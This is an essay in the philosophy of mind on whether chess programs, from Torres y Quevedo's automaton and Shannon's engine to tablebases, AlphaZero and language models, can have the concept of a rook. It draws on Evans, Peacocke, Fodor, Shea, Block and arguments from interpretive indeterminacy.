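# Can a machine have concepts? The case of a chess program's concept of a rook

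## The question and the machines it is asked about

In the philosophy of mind, a concept is roughly what lets someone think about a kind of thing, such as dogs, debts or prime numbers. Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have long asked whether machines can have concepts. Much of their disagreement is about what having a concept consists in, and whether it can be described entirely in terms of physical states, causes, organisation and history. If it can, a machine might have a concept just by fitting that description, whatever the machine is made of.

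Chess makes the question specific. A program moves a rook from a1 to d1, onto an open file (a column with no pawns on it). Does the program have the concept of a rook, or does it only have circuits that produce rook moves? These options may not exclude each other, since on some accounts having the concept means having the right kind of circuits, connected in the right way to the right things.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the founder of information theory, expected that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. Programs passed the best human players decades ago, and the argument continues. Asking about a single concept makes the question easier to handle, and the rook is a favourable case for the machine. A program without eyes, hands or a childhood seems to lack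 much that bears on the concept of a dog, but it is less obvious what it lacks for the concept of a rook, because nearly everything that makes something a rook lies in the rules for using it.

### What a rook is

Chess is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. The eight columns, or files, are lettered a to h, and the eight rows, or ranks, are numbered 1 to 8, so a1 is a corner. Each player starts with two rooks, one in each corner on their side. Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), which apply from 2023, a rook can move any distance along its file or rank, but it cannot pass over another piece or land on one of its own colour. If it lands on an enemy piece, that piece leaves the board.

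Castling is an unusual move in which a king and a rook move together. The king goes two squares towards the rook, and the rook goes to the square the king has just crossed. A player may not castle with a rook that has already moved. Two games can therefore have every piece on the same squares but allow castling with the h1 rook in only one of them, because in the other that rook moved twenty moves earlier and later returned.

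Players also say that a rook is worth about five pawns and belongs on an open file. Shannon lists both maxims and describes them as generalisations from many games, with only a kind of statistical validity. Neither appears in the Laws. Someone who thought a rook moved diagonally would be confused about the piece itself, whereas not having heard that it is worth five pawns would probably only lead them to trade it badly.

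A rook's shape and material hardly matter. The standard piece looks like a small tower, but a coin or a bottle top will do, and in blindfold chess there may be no object at all. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *Upside-down rules?* points out that an upside-down rook is still a rook under FIDE's rules, while US Chess, the American federation, treats it as a queen. Examining the object isn't enough to tell which piece it is, because that depends on the rules in force.

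### Representation, content and concept

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Suppose that, under a chess program's scheme, one bit in its memory is on whenever a white rook is on a1. What the bit stands for, that there is a white rook on a1, is its content. The physical state that carries the content, here an electric charge in a memory cell, is its vehicle. Now suppose the program is playing on a real board, someone nudges the rook to b1, and the sensors miss the move. The bit stays on, so if it was a representation, it is now a false one. This possibility of error distinguishes representation from mere correlation. The puddle under a leaking pipe grows with the leak, but its size cannot misrepresent the leak.

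A concept is a mental item that lets its possessor think about a thing or kind as such, in many different thoughts. The definition says "as such" because a toddler can want to chew a rook without thinking of it as a rook. Someone with the concept can think that this rook is in the way, that rooks cannot jump, or that a bottle top can stand in for a missing rook. A state whose only possible content is "white rook on a1" falls well short of that, and philosophers add further conditions about inference and recombination. Concept possession is whatever must be true of a system for it to have a given concept.

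Researchers who study neural networks often use the word "concept" differently. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) defines a concept as any user-chosen function that takes a chess position and returns a number. A simple example returns 1 if the side to move still has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. The researcher supplies the concept, and the experiment tests whether anything inside the network correlates with it. This is worth measuring, but a positive result does not by itself show that the network has a concept in the philosopher's sense.

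### What "physically characterised" demands

An account of concept possession is physically characterised if it uses only physical states, causes, functional organisation and history, and leaves no mental or semantic term unexplained. Functional organisation is the way a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. "A program has the concept of a rook if it knows how rooks move" is not physically characterised as it stands, because "knows" is a mental term. The account would also have to specify which physical arrangements count as knowing. "This bit means a rook because the programmer meant it to" may well be true, but it too needs a physical account of programmers and what they mean.

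The demand is looser than it sounds, though. The account can include anything in the physical world, past or present, such as boards, opponents, training games, engineers and chess federations. Two machines with identical circuits could therefore differ in their concepts, much as two rooks on h1 can differ in their right to castle because of earlier moves. Systems that have the same concept also need not share any physical part, and whatever human players have in their heads is unlikely to look like a memory chip. A complete physical account of concept possession could also leave open whether the system that has the concept has conscious experience. Whether having a concept requires such experience is a separate dispute.

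### Six machines

Engineers freely say that a machine "stores" the position of a rook. This report uses the word only as engineers' shorthand for now, because part of the dispute is whether any machine stores a position in the full sense, with real content and the possibility of real error.

The oldest of the six machines predates the digital computer. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device in 1912, and demonstrated it in Paris in 1914, that plays a king and rook against a lone king, as Communications of the ACM recounts. According to ChessBase's *Torres y Quevedo's rook endgame automaton*, it moved its pieces with a mechanical arm, detected the opponent's replies with electrical sensors, and forced checkmate every time, though not always in the fewest moves. It had no electronic memory, so the rook's position can only be held in the state of its mechanical parts and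 electrical circuits. The machine chooses its move according to six cases, which the Chessprogramming wiki lists in a table. The first case applies when the black king is in the same zone of the board as the rook. Otherwise the choice depends on vertical distances. For instance, if the black king is more than one square away from the rook, the rook moves down one square. Nothing in the device corresponds to a capture by the rook. None is needed, because the only enemy piece is a king, which the rules do not allow anyone to capture.

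An endgame tablebase is a stored table of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Shannon considered the idea for the whole game, as a "dictionary" with the correct move for every position, and dismissed it because there would be roughly 10^43 entries. For small endings it is practical. There are only 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways to put two kings and a rook on different squares, and many of those are illegal. Programmers generate such a table by starting from the checkmates and working backwards. A program looks up a position by converting it into an index number and reading the entry at that address, which may be no more than a count of moves to mate. The rook's square helps determine which entry the program reads, but the entry need not contain any reference to a rook. The program that built the table used the rules for rook moves, so every entry depends on those rules even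 though the table doesn't contain them.

A conventional chess engine, a program written or trained only to choose chess moves, represents a rook much more explicitly. In Shannon's design the board is a list of 64 numbers, with 4 for a white rook, −4 for a black one and 0 for an empty square. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (Shannon, 1950), written for general readers, describes a separate subprogram for finding the allowed moves of each of the six kinds of piece. On White's turn, the machine runs the fourth subprogram whenever it finds a 4. The subprogram checks one square at a time in each direction along the rank and file, listing moves to empty squares until it reaches a piece, and listing a capture if that piece is an enemy's. A separate routine scores positions and counts each rook as 5. Shannon notes that the queen's subprogram can combine the bishop's and the rook's, so the rook's code can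 run even when there is no rook on the board.

Modern engines usually keep a 64-bit number for each type and colour of piece, with one bit per square. Under a common numbering, a1 is bit 0, h1 is bit 7, a2 is bit 8, and so on up to h8 at bit 63. White's rooks on a1 and h1 are then stored as 2^0 + 2^7 = 129, or 10000001 in binary with 56 zeros in front. Moving the rook from a1 to d1 switches bit 0 off and bit 3 on, which changes 129 to 136. Nothing in the number itself is specific to rooks, since the same 129 in the slot for White's bishops would put bishops on a1 and h1. If anything makes it represent rooks, it is how the rest of the program uses the slot where it is stored.

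DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a search through possible moves with a neural network, a large set of numbers (weights) that training adjusts. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine with a similar design. McGrath and colleagues describe the input to AlphaZero's network as a stack of 8×8 grids. One grid has a 1 wherever the side to move has a rook and 0 everywhere else, another does the same for the opponent's rooks, and four more record which castling rights remain. The input then passes through 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. The designers chose what each input grid represents, but they did not assign any of the activations to rooks. The network's output scores moves, identifying each by starting square, direction and distance rather than by piece, so "from a1, three squares to the right" is the same output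 whether a rook or a queen is on a1. The programmers also gave the search the rules of chess, so AlphaZero would play legal moves even if the network had not learned those rules.

A move-text model is a network trained only to predict the next characters in written records of games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It has no built-in board. The records mark a rook's move with the letter R, except in castling, which is written "O-O", and they don't mention a rook that has not moved. Any information the model has about rooks is spread through its weights and, while it processes a game, its activations. No programmer defined a place to store rook positions, so finding out whether the model tracks them takes an experiment.

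The last machine, a general-purpose language model, also predicts text, but its training text covers nearly everything people write about, including game records, rulebooks, beginners' questions, commentary on famous rook endings, and the bird also called a rook. Its weights and activations are vehicles of the same general sort as the move-text model's, but it can write about rooks as well as move them.

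### Three separate questions

The question of whether a chess program has the concept of a rook combines three questions: whether the program represents rooks at all, whether that representation is a concept, and how anyone could tell.

The conventional engine shows that the first two are distinct. Its bit for a1 is a decent candidate for a representation, because the program acts on it and it can fail to match the board. But Shannon also describes a program that uses all the same piece routines and then picks a legal move at random. Every rook move it makes is legal, yet he could usually checkmate it in four or five moves. If keeping track of rooks and moving them legally were enough for the concept, this program would have it. Many people will be reluctant to accept that, and they then need to explain what is missing. The tablebase makes it hard to answer that the program only needs to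 play better, because a tablebase supports perfect play in the endings it covers but contains hardly anything identifiable as a representation of a rook.

How anyone could tell whether a machine has a concept of a rook depends on the machine. Anyone can read the code of Shannon's program, so the remaining argument is mostly philosophical and concerns what the code amounts to. The networks have no comparable code to read, so researchers have to look for representations from outside. The usual method is probing, and its known weakness is that it does not show causation. McGrath and colleagues say that their own probing measures only a correlation between human concepts and the network's activations. The language model is difficult to judge for another reason. It can explain in good English what a rook is, which none of the other five machines can do, but it learned to do so from text by people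 who already had the concept.

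## What a concept requires beyond telling rooks from other pieces

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that might explain why people hesitate to credit Shannon's random player with the concept of a rook. The proposals don't form a single theory, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought most of them got the nature of concepts backwards. The endgame tablebase and the conventional engine are useful test cases for each proposal.

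### Sorting

The least demanding proposal is that a system has the concept of a rook if it reliably responds to rooks differently from other things. This is plausible to a degree, because a person who could never pick out the rooks in an ordinary set would not seem to have the concept. The philosopher Nicholas Shea notes in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) that much research on animal concepts tests abilities of this kind. Computer scientists often use the word "concept" in a similar way. In *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2025), Banaee and Lowry describe chess positions by seven measurements, such as mobility and pressure, and treat a strategy such as "king attack" as a region in the resulting space. Their program recognises the strategy when a game stays inside the region for consecutive moves and heads towards its centre.

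Sorting pieces is too easy a test of whether something has a concept of a rook. A kitchen scale could tell the rooks in a given set from the pawns. The engine doesn't even sort the pieces, because whoever enters the position has already done so and supplied a 4 for each white rook. A program that uses tablebases also passes in a sense, since it has to open one table when the stronger side has a rook and another when it has a queen. Shea gives the example of listeners, who sort sounds into phonemes, the units that distinguish "bat" from "pat", without needing any concept of a phoneme that they could use in other thoughts.

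Being able to tell rooks from other pieces may not be necessary either. A strong player may not know which pieces are the rooks in an unfamiliar ornamental set, but she still has the concept of a rook.

### Recombination

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a condition on the structure of thought. *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition* (Quilty-Dunn 2020) quotes it as requiring that anyone who can think that a is F have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. A matching requirement applies to the objects they can think about. So someone who can think that the rook is trapped and that the knight is pinned can also think that the rook is pinned and that the knight is trapped. If they couldn't, "the rook is trapped" would look like a single undivided response to a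 situation, with no part that was a concept of a rook. The constraint also fits an explanation of how people can form an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of concepts.

The tablebase does poorly on this requirement because no part of an entry stands for the rook. An entry's address may have a component that depends only on the rook's square, but the program never uses that component by itself.

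The engine can combine "rook" with either colour and any square. Shannon's board format has 64 places, each of which can take 13 values: six kinds of piece in two colours, or empty. It can therefore represent 13^64 arrangements, about 2 × 10^71, far more than the roughly 10^43 positions that Shannon estimated for chess. The arrangements include a board with 64 white rooks and no kings. But the engine cannot represent that a rook is wooden or expensive.

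### Is generality within chess enough?

As Evans worded it, the constraint covers only properties of which the thinker has a conception. The engine has no conception of wood or money, so its inability to think that a rook is wooden or expensive arguably doesn't violate the constraint. Similarly, a child who had never heard of money couldn't think that a rook was expensive, but we wouldn't conclude that the child lacked the concept of a rook. Some philosophers also think the constraint is too demanding. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for it and defends a weaker version that requires the thinker to manage only some reasonable range of combinations. Being able to combine the concept of a rook with every square and both colours might count as a reasonable range.

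One reply is that this makes the constraint too easy to satisfy. A burglar alarm that registers only whether one door is open or closed would satisfy it, because the alarm can represent every combination of its one object and two properties. So the number of objects and properties a system can represent must also matter, and it is hard to say how many are enough.

A more serious problem is how the engine combines representations. Shea distinguishes the way items combine on a map from the way words combine in a sentence. On a map, putting a symbol in a place means that something is at that place. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on his book, quotes his contrast between this "content-specific way" of combining and the "content-general way" found in language and conceptual thought. The engine's board is a map. It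 can show a rook on d1, but it cannot express "no rook can jump" or "if that rook moves, the king is exposed".

Tyler Burge, whose requirement for concepts Quilty-Dunn also discusses, holds that a concept must be able to function in what he calls pure predication. In "that rook is white", the word "rook" helps to pick something out. In "that piece is a rook", it describes something the speaker has already picked out. The program's representation is limited here too, because a 4 in the place for d1 doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

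A thinker can seem to have a concept but lack the equipment to use it. Quilty-Dunn describes one whose working memory is so small that any thought containing a certain complex concept collapses before it is complete. A memory chip might let the thought go through. The chess engine lacks more than memory. Extra memory would let Shannon's program store more positions, but it would still have no thoughts about wood. A programmer would have to add a place to record materials and new routines to use it, whereas a person who learns the word "wooden" can apply it to rooks straight away.

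The engine's missing vocabulary seems less damaging than its missing forms of thought. "Wooden" applies to the physical pieces, and someone who had only ever played blindfold chess might have little use for the word. But "No rook can jump" is about chess, and the engine cannot represent that either. Its rook routine stops at the first piece in the rook's path, so the engine follows the rule, but it has no representation of the rule that it could deny, question or draw a conclusion from. A concept limited to chess could still be a concept, but the engine's 4 looks more like a fragment of one.

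### Thinking about a rook that is not there

Elisabeth Camp, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), adds that a thinker must be able to use a concept without prompting from the surroundings. As Quilty-Dunn quotes her, concepts are abilities that are "systematically recombinable in an actively self-generated, stimulus-independent way". Her reason is that creatures without this freedom are "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments". If an animal represented predators only while it could see or smell one, it could run away, but it couldn't plan tomorrow's route to avoid them.

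The tablebase is almost entirely passive, since it stores each position's result until a program looks it up. The engine spends nearly all its time analyzing positions other than the one on the board. With the rook on a1, it works out what would follow if the rook were on d1, then on d8, then captured, so it can represent a rook on d8 when none is there.

Shea lists several features of systems that plan with a model of the world. One, which can serve as a test, is that they change their behaviour immediately when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose the rules of chess stayed the same but the aim became to get oneself checkmated. A programmer could reverse the scoring in the engine, and its next search would select moves for the new aim. The tablebase would have to be rebuilt, because its entries would still describe play under the old aim.

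It is less clear that the engine's search is "actively self-generated" in Camp's sense. The search starts when it is the engine's turn, follows a fixed procedure and serves only to choose a move. An outside prompt alone doesn't rule out self-generated thought, since a human player also starts thinking about rooks because the clock is running. But unlike the engine, she can also think about rooks when she isn't choosing a move, for instance by wondering after the game whether they are overrated.

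Quilty-Dunn rejects the requirement of stimulus-independent use. He imagines a creature that uses a concept to identify things in perception but doesn't have enough working memory to keep the concept active once the thing is gone. He argues that if extra memory would be enough to let the creature use the concept in other thoughts, it had the concept all along. Stimulus-independent use would then be good evidence of a concept, but its absence might only show a limitation elsewhere in the mind.

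### Required inferences, and Fodor's objection

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke identifies each concept by a possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must do to have it. His standard example is "and". To have that concept, a thinker must find it compelling to infer a conjunction from two separate claims, and each claim from the conjunction. The thinker must find these inferences compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything more basic. Someone who accepted "the rook is on d1 and the king is on g1" but saw no reason to accept that the rook was on d1 would not mean *and* by "and". For a concept such as red, the condition concerns judgements based on how things look.

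A Peacocke-style condition for the rook might require a thinker to find it compelling to go from "this is a rook on a1, and b1, c1 and d1 are empty" to "it can reach d1", and likewise along any other clear rank or file. The condition would also have to rule out other moves, apart from castling, because a queen can make all of a rook's ordinary moves too. The tablebase fails because it never derives a move from the rook's position. Shannon's rook subprogram seems to pass if "finds compelling" has a physical meaning such as "makes the step directly whenever the starting state occurs". On that reading the random player also passes, because it uses the same subprogram, so the condition doesn't explain why people hesitate to credit it with the concept. If finding a step compelling means regarding it as correct, neither program obviously passes, but "regarding as correct" then needs a physical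 explanation too.

Anyone who requires inferences must also decide which ones. Many people play for months before they learn to castle, and it would be strange to say that they had no concept of a rook until then. Fodor held that no particular inferences are required. As Quilty-Dunn quotes him, to have the concept dog is "to be able to think about dogs as such". Anything else a person can do with the concept, such as recognising dogs or drawing conclusions about them, results from having it. On this kind of view, according to *Atomism pluralism and conceptual content* (2020), the concept of a watch could play an "almost arbitrarily bizarre role" in someone's beliefs and inferences and still be the concept of a watch.

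Fodor held that a concept is a mental symbol, a physical item that has a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the wider position, that concepts are mental representations, as the default in cognitive science. Fodor argued that if symbols explain how people are able to draw inferences, it would be circular to say that this ability is what makes something a symbol. Quilty-Dunn goes further, suggesting that having a concept is just storing the right symbol in memory, even if the thinker can never retrieve it. He compares this to ordinary failures of retrieval, such as being unable to recall a pub quiz answer that one turns out to have known.

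The beginner who thinks that rooks move diagonally is a good case for Fodor, because she has a false belief about rooks and could hardly have one if she were unable to think about them. But if a programmer rewrote the subprogram for 4 so that it listed diagonal moves, it would be odd to say that the engine had false beliefs about rooks, because its 4 would now behave exactly like a symbol for bishops. The beginner can point to the corner pieces, ask her opponent and read the rules, so her thoughts are still about rooks even while she is wrong about how they move. An engine on its own has little besides the subprogram to make its 4 stand for rooks.

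*Atomism pluralism and conceptual content* observes that even philosophers who share Fodor's general view tend to make an exception for logical concepts, and possibly mathematical ones, accepting that inferences fix their content. The concept of a rook is arguably closer to these than to the concepts of a dog or a watch. For other concepts, Fodor's view makes everything depend on what gives a symbol its content, which he explained with a theory of causal connections. If the engine's 4 means *rook*, then on the storage view both the random player and the strongest engine have the concept.

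### An item that general reasoning can use

Shea treats a concept as a symbol but sets demanding conditions on its use. In *Concepts at the Interface*, a concept is a freely recombinable element of deliberate thought that also gives access to information held in more specialised systems. *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, another commentary on the book, describes concepts as both units that combine in working memory and labels for large bodies of information. When a player thinks "what if I gave up the rook?", she may picture the resulting position, remember a similar ending and feel some alarm. She can also use the same concept in a simple argument: every piece on the d-file is under attack, the rook is on the d-file, so the rook is under attack.

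In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Shea distinguishes computational steps that are content-specific from those that are not. A step is faithful to content if true inputs guarantee a true output, or at least make one likely. It is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents at its input and output. Going from a certain arrangement of shapes and colours to "that's a cat" is content-specific, because it works for cats and would be wrong for anything else. A step that is not content-specific follows a procedure that works whatever the contents are, as in "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies." Shea argues that human concepts are powerful because the same representation takes part in both kinds of step.

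Looking up a verdict in a tablebase is an extreme case of content-specific computation, because each entry is right for its own position and need not imply anything about the next. The engine is harder to classify because it uses the number 4, which stands for a rook, in both content-specific and general steps. Its rook subprogram is specific to rooks, since the moves it lists would be wrong if 4 stood for a bishop. But an ordinary move from a1 to d1 just copies the number on a1 to d1 and sets a1 to 0, which works for any piece. These general operations only move pieces, compare scores and search through sequences of moves. None of them can take "every piece on the d-file is under attack" as a premise. The engine therefore has a small version of the arrangement Shea describes, confined to chess.

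In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that psychologists use "concept" for several kinds of stored knowledge that have too little in common to form one scientific category. These include prototypes (summaries of typical features), exemplars (memories of particular cases) and theories. A human player probably has all three for the rook: an idea of the usual tower shape, memories of particular endings, and an understanding of the rules. A machine might have something like one of these and nothing like the others. On Machery's view, the question of whether it has the concept of a rook would then have no single answer.

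Shea avoids some of this by treating the concept as the label and keeping it distinct from the knowledge it gives access to. Machery (2026), in a review that shares the book's title, *Concepts at the Interface*, replies that the labelling relation is unclear. Thinking about cats can lead someone to think about poetry, and it is unclear why a visual image of a cat is part of what the label stands for but the poetry is not. The same problem arises for a player whose thoughts about rooks always lead back to a painful defeat in 1998. The engine's arrangement is much tidier, because a 4 on the board selects one known subprogram, but only because so little is connected to the 4.

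Machery's doubt is a good reason for anyone who claims that a machine has a concept to say which ability they mean. The conditions still matter, because recombination and availability to general reasoning are real differences between machines, whatever people call them.

### Perfect play from a table

The tablebase meets almost none of the conditions that require more than sorting pieces. Someone who judges machines by results could fairly ask why that matters, since the tablebase never makes a mistake.

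In a 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One of his sample questions is a rook ending. In modern notation, the questioner has only a king, on e8, and the machine, which is to move, has a king on e6 and a rook on a1. The answer is rook to a8, checkmate. A tablebase for king and rook against king contains that answer.

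In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block extends the same trick to the whole test. His imaginary programmers list everything a judge could type as an opening message and write one sensible reply to each, in the style of his Aunt Bubbles. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and continue until they have covered an hour of conversation. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far in this enormous tree and print the next reply. Block says it "has the intelligence of a jukebox", even though it would do as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles herself.

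Block accepts that nobody could build the machine, but he thinks it still refutes the idea that intelligence consists in passing the test, because a definition has to hold in possible cases as well as actual ones. He also considers the complaint that expecting machines to process information as people do is chauvinistic. He replies that he doesn't object to unfamiliar methods in general, only to this one, which he considers unintelligent however good its results are.

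The computer scientists Maarten van Emden and André Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, are less willing to ignore size. They discuss John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following instructions without understanding the language, and they simplify the room to a lookup table. They argue that Turing was talking about computers that someone could build, and that a table for conversation would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 1,024 words, there are 2^500 sequences of 50 words. They reduce this to 2^498 by assuming that language is three-quarters redundant. The reduction looks like a slip, since that much redundancy would cut 500 bits of information to 125 and leave about 2^125, or 4 × 10^37, likely sequences. Their conclusion still holds, because that is far too many for any computer to store and 50 words is a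 very short conversation.

Van Emden and Vellino describe a real table of this kind, which Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs built for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. It has about four million entries. The side with the queen can win from nearly every position, and masters could ordinarily do so against human opponents. In Toronto in 1977, two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen against Thompson's table and repeatedly failed to win. They wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor Thompson could supply any. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher who reported the episode, concluded that the program had "no conceptual interface".

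Thompson's table is about as clear an example as there could be of handling a rook expertly without a concept of one, clearer even than Block's Aunt Bubbles machine. A programmer thought of each of that machine's clever remarks beforehand, so there is some intelligence in its history, but nobody had thought of the individual moves in Thompson's table. Performance alone therefore can't settle whether a machine has the concept, at least in a domain small enough to list.

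Van Emden and Vellino then compare four ways to program the same ending. The table needs the most memory and the least calculation. A tiny program does the opposite: it contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end. The other two programs are compromises. One uses rules that match classes of positions to moves. The other divides the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only far enough to reach the next goal. Both compromises depend on general descriptions of positions, which look more like the "ideas, concepts, themes, goals" that Michie had found missing. Van Emden and Vellino argue that if memory and processing both cost money, the cheapest program will tend to be one of these compromises, and so will tend to use concepts.

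Michie called this middle region the human window. A person can look up moves in a table, as in a telephone directory, but can't see why they work. The tiny program is understandable, but a person can't carry out its search. Inside the window, a person can both understand the program and carry it out. Storing a skill compactly is therefore not enough, because the most compact of the four programs falls outside the window.

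There is still good reason to connect compactness with concepts, because a short program that handles millions of positions has to reuse its parts. A part that it uses wherever a rook matters is a promising candidate for the recombinable element that Evans's constraint requires. But the reused parts may not correspond to rooks. Ordinary data compression, for example, would shrink Thompson's table without adding anything that represents a rook.

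Van Emden and Vellino treat features that explain the play as necessary for calling it cognitive, but they don't claim that the features found in these programs amount to thought. Michie's window depends on how much people can remember and calculate. A machine could therefore meet Evans's constraint but fall outside the window if it reused and recombined a symbol for rooks in a program too large for any person to follow.

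## Whether the machine's physical states settle which game it plays

A machine can reuse a symbol for rooks only if something inside it stands for rooks in the first place. Shannon chose the number 4 to stand for a white rook, but the machine itself contains only patterns of charge that lead to other patterns of charge. Some philosophers have argued that such patterns leave open what they are about. Their argument, known as the argument from indeterminacy, has two premises and a conclusion:

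1. The physical changes inside a chess program fit more than one interpretation. Under one interpretation a particular state stands for a rook, and under another the same state stands for something else.
2. No physical fact makes one of these interpretations correct and the others incorrect.
3. Therefore no physical fact makes the state stand for a rook.

If the argument works, no physical account of what it is to have the concept of a rook can be right. The argument would apply to people too, because the changes in a brain are also physical. Anyone who accepts it for computers must either say what people have besides physical states or accept that human thoughts about rooks are just as indeterminate.

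The second premise covers every physical fact, including facts about boards, opponents and programmers. Philosophers usually defend it by describing what goes on inside a machine, but this can show only that the machine's internal states don't settle which game it plays.

### One program, two games

The first premise is true of at least some programs, and a very small game is enough to show it. Two players take turns to choose a number from 1 to 9, and neither may choose a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This sounds like an arithmetic exercise, but it is noughts and crosses. The numbers fit into a magic square:

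| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Each row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. These eight lines are also the only ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9. Choosing a number therefore has the same consequences as marking the square that contains it.

Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 7. The first player then takes 2, threatening to make 15 by taking 8, so the second player takes 8. The first player takes 4, which creates two threats, 2 + 4 + 9 and 4 + 5 + 6. The second player can stop only one. On the grid, the first player has taken the centre and then two corners, and is threatening to complete both the left-hand column and a diagonal.

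A program written for one game can play the other with new labels on the keyboard and screen and no change to its internal workings. Suppose one of its states makes it prefer corners. The numbers in the corners are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the same state makes it prefer even numbers. Nothing that happens inside the program gives us a reason to say that the state's content is "corner" rather than "even number".

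In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), Fodor compared a program that plays chess with one that simulates the Six-Day War of 1967, and supposed that a machine would go through exactly the same internal steps whichever program it was running. Rapaport (2015) notes in *On the Relation of Computing to the World* that Fodor took the idea from the philosopher Georges Rey. According to Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Fodor's targets were artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular, which is roughly the theory that the meaning of a word is a procedure a computer could carry out. If one procedure can serve for both a rook and a column of tanks, the procedure alone can't be what makes a word mean "rook".

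A realistic simulation of the war would have internal states very different from a chess engine's. For the two to match, the armies would have to take turns, and some unit would have to travel any distance in a straight line but never diagonally. That would be a very poor simulation, but the argument only requires that it be possible. Rapaport also describes a more ordinary case of the same kind. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure and thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. He solved their problem in those terms, and they understood his solution as chemistry.

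Some reinterpretations make a program's output wrong. Rapaport discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, in which two computers run the same program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given the numerals 115 and 20, the program prints 5, which is correct in base 10. But in base 13 the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. If the right interpretation must make the program mostly succeed, base 13 is therefore excluded. The same rule wouldn't exclude the number game, because the chess program plays equally well under both interpretations.

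### What symmetry leaves open in chess

Even someone who knew that a program was playing noughts and crosses couldn't work out from its internal changes which corner was which, because all eight rotations and reflections of the grid preserve the winning lines. Chess also has some symmetry of this kind.

We can reflect a chessboard from left to right, so that the a-file becomes the h-file, the b-file becomes the g-file, and so on. If we ignore castling, every legal move in the original position then corresponds to a legal move in the reflected one. A rook that could go from a1 to d1 becomes a rook that can go from h1 to e1. Pawns still move forwards and capture diagonally, and a king in check is still in check. As far as legal moves are concerned, the bit that supposedly stands for a white rook on a1 could equally stand for one on h1, as long as we reinterpret the other bits to match.

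Castling breaks the left-right symmetry. When a white king castles with the h1 rook, it goes from e1 to g1. The reflected move would take a king from d1 to b1, which no rule allows. The starting position is also asymmetric, because the queens start on the d-file and the kings on the e-file. A full chess program therefore contains enough information to distinguish the a-file from the h-file, although a program that only handles endings may not.

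In an endgame of king and rook against king, there are no pawns to show which way is forwards. The board can also be turned through 90 degrees without affecting the legal moves, so files and ranks are interchangeable. Programmers use these symmetries to make tablebases smaller, since one entry can serve for up to eight positions.

Another symmetry holds even with castling. If you swap the colours of all the pieces, turn rank 1 into rank 8, rank 2 into rank 7 and so on, and let the other player move, every legal move again has a counterpart. The two sides differ only by the convention that White moves first.

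All these transformations turn rooks into rooks. They leave open which square or player a state is about, but not which kind of piece, unless some other piece could take over the rook's role in the rules. This indeterminacy is much smaller than Fodor's, under which the state need not be about chess at all.

### The argument about Deep Blue

In 2009, commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued about whether there is any chess in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument grew out of a discussion of colour. Mitchell Porter doubted that the experience of blue could be found in moving atoms, and another commenter asked whether he could see the chess in the atoms of a chess computer.

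Porter asked in return whether there is tennis in a brick wall. A wall can return a serve and keep up a rally, and it systematically changes the state of the game by reversing one component of the ball's momentum. The reply was that someone who knew nothing about chess could learn the rules by playing Deep Blue, but nobody could learn the rules of tennis from a wall. Porter answered that the learner would already have to know that Deep Blue was a game-playing device and how to interact with it. To anyone without that knowledge, Deep Blue is just a complicated object with a finite number of states. He accepted that chess is related to the machine's state-transition diagram (a chart of which state follows which), but denied that anyone could infer the game from the diagram alone.

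He also pointed out that the game a person learns from the machine depends on what that person is trying to do. Someone who wanted to have as many moves as possible, and to leave the opponent as few as possible, would learn to play for a particular kind of draw. But another commenter noticed that the machine's behaviour reveals its aim, because it steers towards different final positions depending on which side it is playing. An observer who assumed that it was trying to achieve something, and knew that it might be playing a game, could work out the board, the moves and the goal of checkmate.

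This seems a good answer to the worry about aims, but it doesn't refute Porter's claim about the diagram. If the same observer studied a program for noughts and crosses, they could learn everything about the game's structure without learning whether it was about squares or numbers.

Porter drew the stronger conclusion that an object becomes part of a game when someone uses it in the game, which takes a mind that interprets the object as having that role. On this view, if a copy of Deep Blue formed by chance in intergalactic space and began to play against itself, it would be playing only what he and another commenter called "zombie chess".

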